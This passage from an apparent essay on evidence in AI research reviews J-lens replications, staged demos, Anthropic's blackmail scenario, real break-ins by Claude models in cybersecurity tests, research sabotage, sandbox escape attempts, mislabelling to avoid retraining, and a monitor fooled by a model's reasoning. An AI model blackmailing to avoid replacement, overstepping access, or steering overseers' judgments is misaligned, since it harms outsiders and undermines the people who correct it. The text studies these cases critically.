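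The group also reported a new finding about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Some tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in the readouts on ambiguous sentences. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally explained the pun, but when the researchers steered against these tokens, it discussed the health benefits of eggs. Nanda notes that they hand-picked the completions they showed. They then ran each of six prompts 50 times and found that the model recognised the context less often under this steering. However, removing the tokens' directions without pushing against them had little effect, and the group had chosen the prompts because the tokens were prominent there. An outside replication can therefore introduce new demonstrations, and readers have to ask the same questions about how the researchers chose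 them.

### The experimenter's regress

Nanda writes that the failures with rhymes and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his group or to Qwen's weaker abilities. Both explanations are reasonable, but they raise a problem that the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. Collins studied physicists who tried to repeat Joseph Weber's claimed detection of gravitational waves around 1970. They needed a good detector to know whether the waves were there, but they could only judge a detector by whether it gave the right result. A failure could therefore mean either that Weber was wrong or that the new detector was faulty. The Royal Society had faced the same problem when the water did not fall and it blamed a leaking pump.

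Suppose a competent attempt would succeed 80% of the time if the claim is true of Qwen, and 5% of the time if it is false. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, which cuts the odds on the claim to roughly a fifth of what they were. If half of all attempts fail because of some unrelated mistake, the ratio becomes 0.6 ÷ 0.975, or about 0.62, and a failure is much weaker evidence against the claim. A success has a ratio of 16 in both cases (0.8 ÷ 0.05 and 0.4 ÷ 0.025).

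It therefore makes sense for Nanda to give his successes more weight than his failures, provided that a faulty experiment can't succeed by accident. Faulty experiments on model internals sometimes do, as the misleading directions in GPT-2 showed. The word-association test is another reason for caution, because its scores were low and the group judged it a success only after looking at the examples. They had a good reason, since the test accepted only one correct answer, but someone hoping for a failure could have stopped at the scores.

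Some evidence supports Nanda's explanation that Qwen is less capable. Swaps worked more often on Sonnet than on the smaller Haiku. The group's quick trial on a much larger Qwen model also gave reasonable results, though they didn't check it closely. The small number of texts is a poor explanation, because Gurnee and colleagues found that ten were nearly enough on Sonnet 4.5.

Physicists can partly escape the regress by testing a detector on a signal they have produced themselves. The equivalent for Qwen would be to look for the planned rhyme with a method other than the J-lens. Researchers could first confirm that Qwen reliably writes rhyming couplets, then compare its average activations before lines that end in "night" and lines that end in "day", and use the difference to try to swap one ending for the other. If this changed the rhyme where the J-lens had failed, the problem would be the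 J-lens or how the group built it. If neither method worked at any layer, Qwen probably doesn't plan its rhymes as Claude does. Gurnee and colleagues similarly checked Claude's arithmetic and found the steps at the same depths with both methods.

### Tests that Anthropic didn't ask for

Anthropic released its code and the prompts from its experiments, so anyone with an open model can try the J-lens. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an interactive website built with Anthropic's cooperation, lets visitors look for the spider concept in Qwen. People who run the code can also choose which concept to change, whereas Golden Gate Claude let users see the effect of changing only one, the Golden Gate Bridge.

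The least favourable result comes from *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The experimenter built a J-lens from 30 texts, then from 150 in case 30 were too few, and both times it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers. The J-lens ranked the correct answer 11,184th in the first layer and gave it a single-digit rank only in the last. According to the post, the J-lens did worse even on the task where the theory predicts it will do better.

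The regress arises in this experiment too. The J-lens did worst at predicting the next word, but that doesn't contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who found that it was also the worst of the three at this on Claude. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, and they admit that they don't know whether small models have a workspace. But if supporters can set aside every failure on a small model, they need to specify how large a model must be before a failure counts. The post also discusses a reader's suggestion that the J-lens is partly listing common tokens. Nanda had a related worry about the multilingual results, where English words might rank highly only because they are frequent.

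Other people have built the method from scratch or extended it. *JLence* implements it in new code for small Qwen and Gemma models, apparently written without knowledge that Anthropic had released its own. This tests whether the written instructions are complete, as Boyle hoped his would be. The slopes it calculates matched the directly measured effects of small changes to within about 1% to 2%. That shows that the code calculates the right quantity, but not that the quantity reveals a workspace. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the paper, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that none of this demonstrates subjective experience or its absence. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* measures the computing resources needed to run the lens on another version of GPT-2 and explicitly makes no claim about a workspace.

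Several other releases are tools for future tests. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for eight models, *jspace-lenses* provides them for a Llama and a Qwen model, and *Jacobian Lens* provides more, made with Anthropic's own code. Reusing these files saves work, but any mistake in a file will affect everyone who uses it, much as Boyle's spectators all saw the effects of the same leak. *JLence* is more useful for catching such mistakes because its developer worked from the description of the method.

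Open models also allow tests that outsiders can't run on Claude. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* covers 24 training stages of one model, whose developers released its earlier versions. Gurnee and colleagues don't know when the J-space first appears in training or whether it appears suddenly, and its data could help answer both questions.

The most useful next replication would repeat the Spanish and French experiment on several open models. It should use at least a hundred passages, swap the language at every word instead of only in the question, and include a swap between two unrelated directions of the same size. The researchers should define success in advance and confirm that each model can do the tasks without intervention. If direct answers changed with the swap but continuations didn't, the evidence for the J-space's selective role would no longer depend on eight passages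 and one company's models. If continuations changed too, the original result might have been due to where the original experiment made the swap.

Even a perfect result on Qwen wouldn't verify the figures for Claude. To verify those, Anthropic could accept sealed test questions from critics it hadn't chosen, run them on Claude with random swaps mixed in, and publish every answer.

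## What do staged capability and misconduct demonstrations predict?

Most people have never seen a steered feature or a J-lens readout. They form their ideas about what happens inside AI models from what the models do in public, such as a video of a model seeming to follow a magic trick, or a news story about a model that threatened to expose an affair. They may infer from the video that the model understands what it sees, and from the news story that it wants to survive.

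One genuine example shows that a model can do something, but anyone deciding whether to give it access to a company's email also needs to know how often it will misbehave. Knowing why it misbehaves helps predict what it will do in situations nobody has tested, because a model that blackmails to save itself will behave differently elsewhere from one that blackmails because the story seems to call for it.

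### What capability demonstrations leave out

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, its new family of models, with a video that appeared to show a live conversation that never took place. A person talked, drew, held up objects and moved cups around, and Gemini seemed to follow along and answer. Google disclosed in the small print only that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, according to Laptop Mag's *Google’s Gemini AI demo is too good to be true (literally)*. A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the video's makers had used still frames from the footage and typed their prompts, as Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* recounts.

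Google defended the video. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, called it "completely real", though shortened (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Gemini's co-lead, Oriol Vinyals, also said that the prompts and outputs were real, and that Google had made the video to inspire developers (The Decoder, 2023, *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo*).

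If Vinyals is right, Gemini could give these answers to these pictures and words. But viewers thought they were watching something harder. A player following a cup game has to notice which moments matter, and whoever picked the still frames had already done much of that for Gemini. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* points out that Google had also admitted in writing that Gemini sometimes got the game wrong, for example when someone swapped two empty cups. People who only watched the video didn't learn this.

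A computer-checked proof is a much better demonstration of capability. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). They proved that the equations can "blow up", giving infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Each step of a computer-checked proof is written in a formal language, and a program checks that it follows from earlier steps. Doubters can run the checker themselves instead of trusting OpenAI or a witness. The proof is also valid no matter how many other attempts failed.

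People still have to read the theorem, since the checker doesn't test whether it answers the question they care about. OpenAI's theorem includes the outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without one, as Terence Tao reported that month. The OpenAI proof also doesn't show how the agents reasoned or where their ideas came from, and the checker would accept it whatever the source. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

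Solving one very hard problem also doesn't guarantee that a model will reliably solve easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those in the same group need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

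Suppose a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts. Of the 15 ways to pick four of those attempts, five leave out the wrong answer, so the chance that all four picked answers are right is 5 ÷ 15, or about 33%. If the same is true of every question in a group of four, the chance that all 16 picked answers are right is only about 1.2% (0.33⁴). But every pick of four attempts includes at least one right answer, so someone who could retry and keep the best answer to each question would make the model look perfect.

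| Model | Right on one try | At least one right in 16 | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

A patient demonstrator could show the results in the third column, which hardly distinguish the best model from the worst.

The last column exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of the models they first tried got it wrong, and they wanted failures with "shock value". They also can't tell whether people are more dependable by this measure, because they asked people only one question from each group. People got 90.8% of those right, and someone who made random errors at that rate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶).

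The software around a model can also change its score. ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize, measures reasoning in interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, according to his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra therefore looks much better or somewhat worse than Fable, depending on which Astra score people hear. The 100% is good evidence that Astra can do the task, but the standard scores are better for comparing models. Leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize launched the test in March, so demonstrations of what AI can't do also go out of date quickly.

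### A model that blackmails an executive

The best-known demonstration of misconduct is *Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in June 2025. Its researchers and outside collaborators invented a company and gave a model access to the company's email. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the model's mission was to promote American industrial competitiveness. It then read that the company was adopting a more global outlook and would replace the model immediately, and that the executive in charge was hiding an affair. Other messages discouraged it from appealing to anyone else.

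All 16 models tested sometimes threatened to expose the executive. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls 79% the lowest rate, but the headline chart, which the software developer Simon Willison describes, covered only five of the 16 models.

Each rate in the chart comes from 100 runs, so the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4 is roughly 90% to 98%. This estimate is fairly precise, but it applies to only one story. In a control condition without the threats to the model and its mission, the models behaved harmlessly, with one exception.

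Anthropic acknowledged that it had deliberately closed off the ethical ways to succeed and that it knew of no such case in real use. Its researchers also suggested that the model may have used the affair simply because the story included it. They called this a "Chekhov's gun" effect, after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and it blackmailed far more often when it wrote that the situation was real. LaSalle Falconer's *We taught AI to win at all costs* (2025) gives the rates as 55% when it judged the situation real and 6.5% when it judged it a test. The gap could mean that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, so that tests understate the danger. But whatever led the model to write "test" in some runs may also have made it more cautious in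 them. Even the higher rate is far below the original 96%, so if the scenario was otherwise the same, the instruction itself reduced the blackmail.

Later experiments support these doubts. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers asked four models whether they were being tested and found signs that models took the question itself as evidence of a test. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers told a specially trained version of the open model Qwen3.6-27B that the blackmail scenario was a real deployment. The model blackmailed in 13 of 120 runs without this statement and in 8, 13 or 20 with it, depending on where the statement was placed. The statement had no clear effect, though this model seldom mentioned a test even without it.

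A model can also suspect it is being tested without saying so anywhere researchers can see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), GPT-5 never mentioned being tested, but the evaluators could not see its reasoning.

### The comparison with talking apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare studies like this one to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. They take seriously the risk of scheming, where an AI covertly and strategically pursues goals that people don't want it to have. They criticise the studies' methods because they want better evidence about that risk.

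The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs in a few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as a new phrase, though she may just have named two things she saw. Francine Patterson reported over 1,000 signs from a gorilla, Koko. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when Terrace recorded and counted all Nim's exchanges with his trainers, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it, much as people had prompted Clever Hans. In one 16-sign "sentence", Nim asked for an orange over and over, with no grammar. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published these results.

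Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for the same reliance on anecdotes. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to deceive a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle designed to keep bots out. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing. This criticism applies less to the blackmail study, which reports rates and has a control condition.

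Their criticism about theory is harder to answer. They argue that researchers haven't specified what distinguishes scheming from following instructions or playing a part. The model might have sent its threat to keep itself running, to serve the mission it had been given, or to continue the story in the obvious way. The control condition doesn't settle which, because removing the threat to the model also removes the story it might have been continuing.

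Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless test with the same structure as the shutdown experiments, in which researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model wavers as much as it does over shutting itself down, conflicting instructions explain the wavering. The blackmail scenario needs a different control, such as a version where the person having the affair is a colleague with no say in replacing the model. If the model threatened this colleague as often as the executive, it would be using the affair because it was there, but if it threatened only the executive, it would be pursuing some aim.

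Summerfield and colleagues reject the argument that a single example is enough when the stakes are high. They note that a tennis player who calls one good serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a repeated pattern can show which. They also warn that lowering the standard of evidence for frightening claims encourages groupthink. They are right about what people should believe, but people can take precautions before they are sure. The blackmail researchers advised against giving models tools and sensitive information with little oversight, and knowing that the behaviour can happen is enough to justify that advice.

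Summerfield and colleagues accept another objection, that AI improves quickly while apes don't. A test can also miss an ability that its subject has. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes how dogs failed an early test of tracking hidden objects because the container used to move the object distracted them. Similarly, the absence of scheming in one scenario is weak evidence that a model wouldn't scheme in another.

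Researchers can study motive with better controls, such as varying the stated consequence of a model's answer. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, showed models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was always no. In one version, they told the judge that developers would use transcripts labelled "no" to train future models not to refuse in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. When they reversed the stated consequence, the rate fell to 16.7%.

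The transcripts stayed the same, so the change must have come from the stated use of the label. This is better evidence of motive than a sinister quotation would be, but only in the sense that the expected consequence affected the answer. The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models often treat as morally important. Stricter labelling rules cut the wrong labels to 6.7%, but many of the other attempts produced no usable label, mostly because the model refused to give one.

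### What happened on the real internet

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth incident. The test prompts described fictional targets and an environment without internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach the real internet.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model got into an outside system but stopped when it identified its target as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly tried to abandon an impossible task, but another fault prevented it from doing so, and it then broke into an outside system.

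In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, an analyst jokes that Anthropic was boasting. Anthropic may benefit from the impression that its models are powerful, but it also admitted that its safety tests had missed the problem. These incidents, unlike the blackmail scenario, were not designed to make a model misbehave. They also weren't a controlled comparison, as Anthropic cautioned.

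| What people might predict from the blackmail study | What the four incidents showed |
|---|---|
| A model may harm outsiders while pursuing its assigned task | Supported |
| Safety training won't reliably prevent this | Supported |
| Models will act to protect themselves from replacement | No sign of any goal beyond the task |
| Models will try to hide what they did | No attempt found |
| Models behave worse when they think the situation is real | No consistent pattern |

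Lynch and colleagues describe the closest real parallel to the blackmail. An AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its change to the software library matplotlib, to make him reverse the decision. This one case shows that an agent outside the laboratory can try to coerce a person.

Anthropic first explained the incidents by saying that Claude had believed the targets were simulated. In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic admitted that it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when researchers showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to fresh copies of the model, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Clearer signs that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic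 concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that let it continue, though Anthropic's interpretability methods supported this only weakly.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, wrote that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers re-ran the model from points in the incident, it acted on the real target about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was long established barely changed the rate (67%), but a notice that access wasn't allowed cut it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. This experiment is useful for prediction because it suggests that clear limits on permission would have stopped this model, while more evidence that the target was real would not.

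Frequency is harder to estimate. The three incidents in the July report involved six of the 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. But most of the other runs may not have offered the same opportunity, so the risk could be much higher in runs that do. Faulty configuration also doesn't explain every case. In a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. These figures don't apply directly to ordinary use, because the tests asked models to break into systems and removed the usual safeguards.

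After the incidents, Anthropic simulated them, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so at rates of 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the models treated the environment, or the people in it, as fake. This is the opposite of what happened with Claude Opus 4 in the blackmail scenario, but it's hard to interpret because the environment really was simulated. A model that is reckless only in simulations would get the same score as one that calls any situation a simulation when that suits it, but only the second would be dangerous on the real internet.

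### How to make a scenario predictive

Even a realistic scenario shows only how often a model misbehaves once a certain situation has arisen. To predict misconduct in use, a company also has to know how often each situation occurs:

expected cases = sum over all situations of (number of times the situation occurs × misconduct rate in that situation)

Suppose a company's email agent handles ten million tasks a year, and its records show 100 in which its assigned goal conflicts with someone's decision. In 95 of these conflicts, the agent can object or ask for help, and it misbehaves in 2% of staged versions. In the other five, it has no acceptable way to succeed, and it misbehaves in 50% of staged versions. The company should expect 95 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.5 = 4.4 cases of misconduct a year. If it applied the 96% rate from the blackmail study to all 100 conflicts, it would expect 96 cases.

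The staged rates have to come from varied scenarios, because a single scenario can give a misleading picture of a model. Anthropic also tested whether models would try to escape a restricted environment during ordinary programming work. Mythos 5.1 never tried, although its rate of severe harm in the simulated cyberattack was 33%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried in 70% of runs, while its harm rate in the cyberattack was 27%.

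Lynch and colleagues found a similar difference between models in a scenario about sabotaging research. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other 11 models never did. But the researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, and another model might have interfered in a different version. Zero cases in 20 runs is also compatible with a true rate of about 14% (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

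Scenarios also lose their value once developers train on them. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that training a model on cases like a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Evaluators therefore need to keep some scenarios secret, including dull ones and ones that give the model an acceptable way out.

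The company in the example should write down its estimate of 4.4 cases before the year begins, then look for real ones. Reading randomly chosen tasks would almost certainly find none, so the company would need an automated search. It could plant known examples in the records to learn how many cases the search misses. If the search found 40 of 50 planted cases and four real ones, the true number would probably be about five.

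The planted cases should include some in which the model gives a plausible excuse. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as not real. When researchers removed that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

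## Do demonstrations persuade audiences or divide them?

People come to a demonstration with opinions, including opinions about the laboratory giving it. Suppose an audience watches a researcher turn up the apology feature. Beforehand, the hopeful half of the audience think there is a 60% chance that it would work reliably on new questions, and the doubtful half think there is a 20% chance. Afterwards, the hopeful half say 80% and the doubtful half say 10%. The demonstration has persuaded people a little on average, from 40% to 45%. But the gap between the two halves has grown from 40 points to 70, which is belief polarization. If a later test finds that the feature usually fails, the hopeful half have also gained false confidence.

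Researchers can measure the average shift in belief by asking people the same question before and after a demonstration. Detecting polarization also requires recording what each person believed at the start, and detecting false confidence requires knowing the right answer. No published experiment appears to have done any of this for a demonstration of a language model's internals. The closest evidence comes from political psychology, research on scientific explanations, and other uses of AI, so applying it to demonstrations of steered features is an inference.

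### Evidence that people move apart, and evidence that they don't

Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the classic experiment on polarization in 1979. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students thought the study that agreed with them was better done and more convincing. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters said they had become more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against.

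That experiment had few participants, and it relied on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Someone who has spent an hour defending an opinion may feel that it has strengthened when it hasn't. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for the same effect in three much larger experiments, on gun control (about 2,100 participants), the minimum wage (1,200) and the death penalty (700). They assigned evidence at random and compared the opinions of people who had received different evidence. On average, people moved slightly towards the evidence they were given, whichever side they had started on. Coppock's 2023 book *Persuasion in Parallel* reports the same pattern in many more experiments.

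The larger experiments deserve more weight, so the best starting guess is that an AI demonstration moves believers and sceptics in the same direction. But participants in those experiments mostly read ordinary arguments and research findings. Viewers of a company's demonstration, by contrast, have to guess how the company chose it, and they may guess very differently.

### Why a look inside is satisfying

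The evidence for false confidence is stronger. For the 2008 paper *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some good and some that just restated the finding. They added a logically irrelevant sentence about the brain to half the explanations, such as a mention of scans showing frontal lobe activity. On a scale from −3 to 3, 81 adults with no training in the subject rated the bad explanations at about −0.7 without the brain sentence and about 0.2 with it. Twenty-two students on a neuroscience course also rated bad explanations higher with the sentence, even at the end of the course. Forty-eight experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when these included the irrelevant neuroscience.

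Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues replicated the effect in 2015 and found that adding a picture of a brain made no further difference. Robert Michael and colleagues had already found, in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people, that brain images had little or no persuasive power. The words seem to matter more than the pictures. In 2016 Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also prefer explanations in other fields when they mention a more basic science, such as a biological explanation that includes irrelevant chemistry.

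If this carries over to AI, "the apology feature became active" will sound like a better explanation of an apology than "the customer was upset", even when the feature explains nothing. The experts' results suggest that training can protect people, but it may have to be in the right subject. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues published *Interpreting Interpretability*, a study of data scientists using two popular tools that display how much each input contributed to a prediction. They planted faults in data, watched 11 people work with it, and then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the displays too much, and few could accurately describe what the displays showed. One planted fault produced a suspicious spike at age 38, and people could think of a reason why such a spike made sense.

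These people build models for a living, so ordinary technical skill didn't protect them. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) adds that people who have spent a long time designing a model are more inclined to accept explanations that fit their existing beliefs. Kaur's participants were using tools, though, and nobody was trying to impress them. A demonstration might mislead people more than a tool does because its makers choose the best case, or less because the audience expects them to choose it.

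*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026), an experiment on fact-checking, suggests that trust also affects what people look at. In the experiment, 208 crowdworkers received advice from an AI system, sometimes with a written explanation, and could always open the documents the system had used. Most found the documents more useful than anything else, but those who said they relied heavily on the system tended to use its explanations, while those who relied on it less tended to use the documents. This is only a correlation, but if the same is true of interpretability, a page of transcripts will mostly satisfy people who already trust the laboratory, while sceptics will want the data.

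### Two observers of the same demonstration

Two people can see the same demonstration, reason correctly and still disagree more than they did before. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has found a real apology feature. The laboratory then shows them its three apologies about an invoice.

Ana thinks that the laboratory would have this effect to show with probability 0.8 if the claim were true and 0.2 if it were false. Her likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Ben thinks that a laboratory with a solid result would publish a full evaluation, and would put on a show like this with a probability of only 0.3. If the result were weak, he thinks, the probability of a show would be 0.6. His ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5. Each of them multiplies their starting odds of 1 to 1 by their ratio:

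Ana: odds of 4 to 1, or 4 ÷ 5 = 80%

Ben: odds of 0.5 to 1, or 0.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 33%

Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp analysed cases like this in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014). If two people agree on how probable the evidence would be under each hypothesis, seeing it must shift their beliefs in the same direction. Their beliefs can shift in opposite directions if they disagree on another question that affects what the evidence means. Ana and Ben disagree about how the laboratory decides what to show.

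A second demonstration of the same kind would widen the gap between Ana and Ben. If they treat it as independent of the first, Ana goes from 80% to 94% and Ben from 33% to 20%. The gap would shrink if the laboratory instead let a stranger pick the concept and the questions, and Ana and Ben agreed that success would be ten times as likely if the claim were true than if it were false. From the same starting points, success would take Ana to 98% and Ben to 83%, reducing the gap from 47 points to about 14.

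Ben's drop to 33% makes sense only if he believes that a laboratory with good evidence would have presented something better. Distrusting the laboratory's motives isn't enough. If he thought it would give the same demonstration whether the claim was true or false, his ratio would be 1 and he should stay at 50%. He could check his belief by looking up how earlier demonstrations fared in later tests. If polished demonstrations with no success rates usually did badly, Ana has given this one too much credit.

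### Distance from the work

Harry Collins, the sociologist who studied the staged train crash and the search for gravitational waves, has another explanation for why audiences are so certain. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he repeats his maxim that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". The further people are from the research, he says, "the more decisively perfect—or wrong—it looks". Scientists know how much skill and judgment went into a result and how many things might have gone wrong. Most of that knowledge is hard to write down, so it is lost as the result moves from the laboratory to a paper and then to a news story.

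The researchers who changed the rabbit in Claude's verse to a mouse know that the change worked about half the time. Someone who has seen only the verse has no reason to think of a failure rate. Collins's point also applies to people who dismiss the verse as a trick, since they haven't seen the controls either and may be just as certain.

Donald MacKenzie studied the engineers and officials behind nuclear missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), and found that the engineers who produced the accuracy figures were quite uncertain about them. People who supported the missile programme but didn't do the measurements were the most confident, and outsiders hostile to the programme were the least confident. On this view, distance from the work makes people certain if they trust the institution. Collins and MacKenzie both drew on case studies, and nobody has checked whether either pattern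 holds for AI.

One survey from March 2026 is consistent with the idea that people who know less about a subject are easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard University about the danger AI could pose to humanity's existence. The audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%. The more familiar people already were with the subject, the less their estimates changed (a correlation of −0.38). Those whose estimates rose more also tended to gain more confidence (a correlation of 0.29, p = 0.006). That correlation and p-value imply a sample of roughly 90 people.

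The researchers interpret the link between probability and confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But nobody knows the correct probability, so the link could equally mean that a good talk makes people overconfident. The audience had also chosen to attend. The median can rise even if a minority moves the other way, so the figure of 70% doesn't rule out polarization.

### LaMDA and the edited interview

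In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, published a long conversation with LaMDA, a chatbot the company had not yet released. Lemoine had been testing whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language, and had come to believe it was sentient. LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off, which they compared to death, and included the claim that it was "in fact, a person".

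Lemoine and a collaborator had assembled the interview from several chat sessions. They disclosed this and said they had edited some of their own questions for readability, but never LaMDA's answers. According to news reports, the document Lemoine had circulated inside Google combined nine conversations from two days, and the pair had cut some digressions and reordered some exchanges. So the answers were genuine, but readers couldn't tell what LaMDA had said in the missing parts.

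The questions were a bigger problem than the editing. Just before LaMDA called itself a person, Lemoine said he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A program trained to continue conversations agreeably would probably say yes whether or not it felt anything, so the answer is little evidence either way. As a control, Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd behaviour of AI, asked GPT-3, another language model, almost the same question with "a squirrel" in place of "sentient". GPT-3 agreed that it would like everyone at Google to know it was a squirrel.

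Google said its ethicists and technical staff had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a good deal of evidence that it wasn't. The company put him on leave, then dismissed him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. The linguist Emily Bender said people had built machines that generate words mindlessly but hadn't learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the claim nonsense. But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, one of the Google executives who had examined and rejected Lemoine's claims, wrote in The Economist that week that he had felt the ground shift under his feet when he talked to LaMDA.

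Lemoine and Agüera y Arcas had both used the system, while most of the critics had only read about it, but that difference can't fully explain the disagreement. Lemoine said he recognised a person when he talked to one, and had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. He and Bender therefore disagreed about what talking like a person is evidence of, and a longer transcript wouldn't have resolved their disagreement.

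### From the J-space paper to the headlines

The debate over J-space in July 2026 was better informed, because this time Anthropic had published interventions, success rates and outside commentary. People still disagreed about what the evidence meant. Some were responding to the paper and others to Anthropic's summary, which differs from the paper in tone and sometimes in content.

| Subject | The researchers' paper | Anthropic's announcement |
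|---|---|---|
| Subjective experience | Takes no position | The experiments don't show it, and perhaps no experiment could |
| The word "damn" in the readout after Claude fails to suppress a thought | A tentative, speculative sign of self-monitoring, with no evidence that the failure causes the word | "as though Claude is recognizing its own lapse" |
| Blackmail when researchers suppress signs that Claude suspects a test | 13 of 180 runs, up from none | "some of the time" |
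| The older logit lens | Finds much of the same content in later layers | No mention |
| Where the workspace ends | The judgment was "somewhat post-hoc" | No mention |

Nothing in the right-hand column is false, and a summary has to leave things out. Anthropic also states clearly that the lens is imperfect and that the model's workspace differs from the brain's. But the announcement often uses phrases such as "how Claude's mind works" and "what Claude is thinking but not saying". A reader who accepts these phrases has accepted much of the interpretation before reaching the section on consciousness. Such wording can affect what readers believe. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that the way people hear language models described influences which mental capacities they attribute to them.

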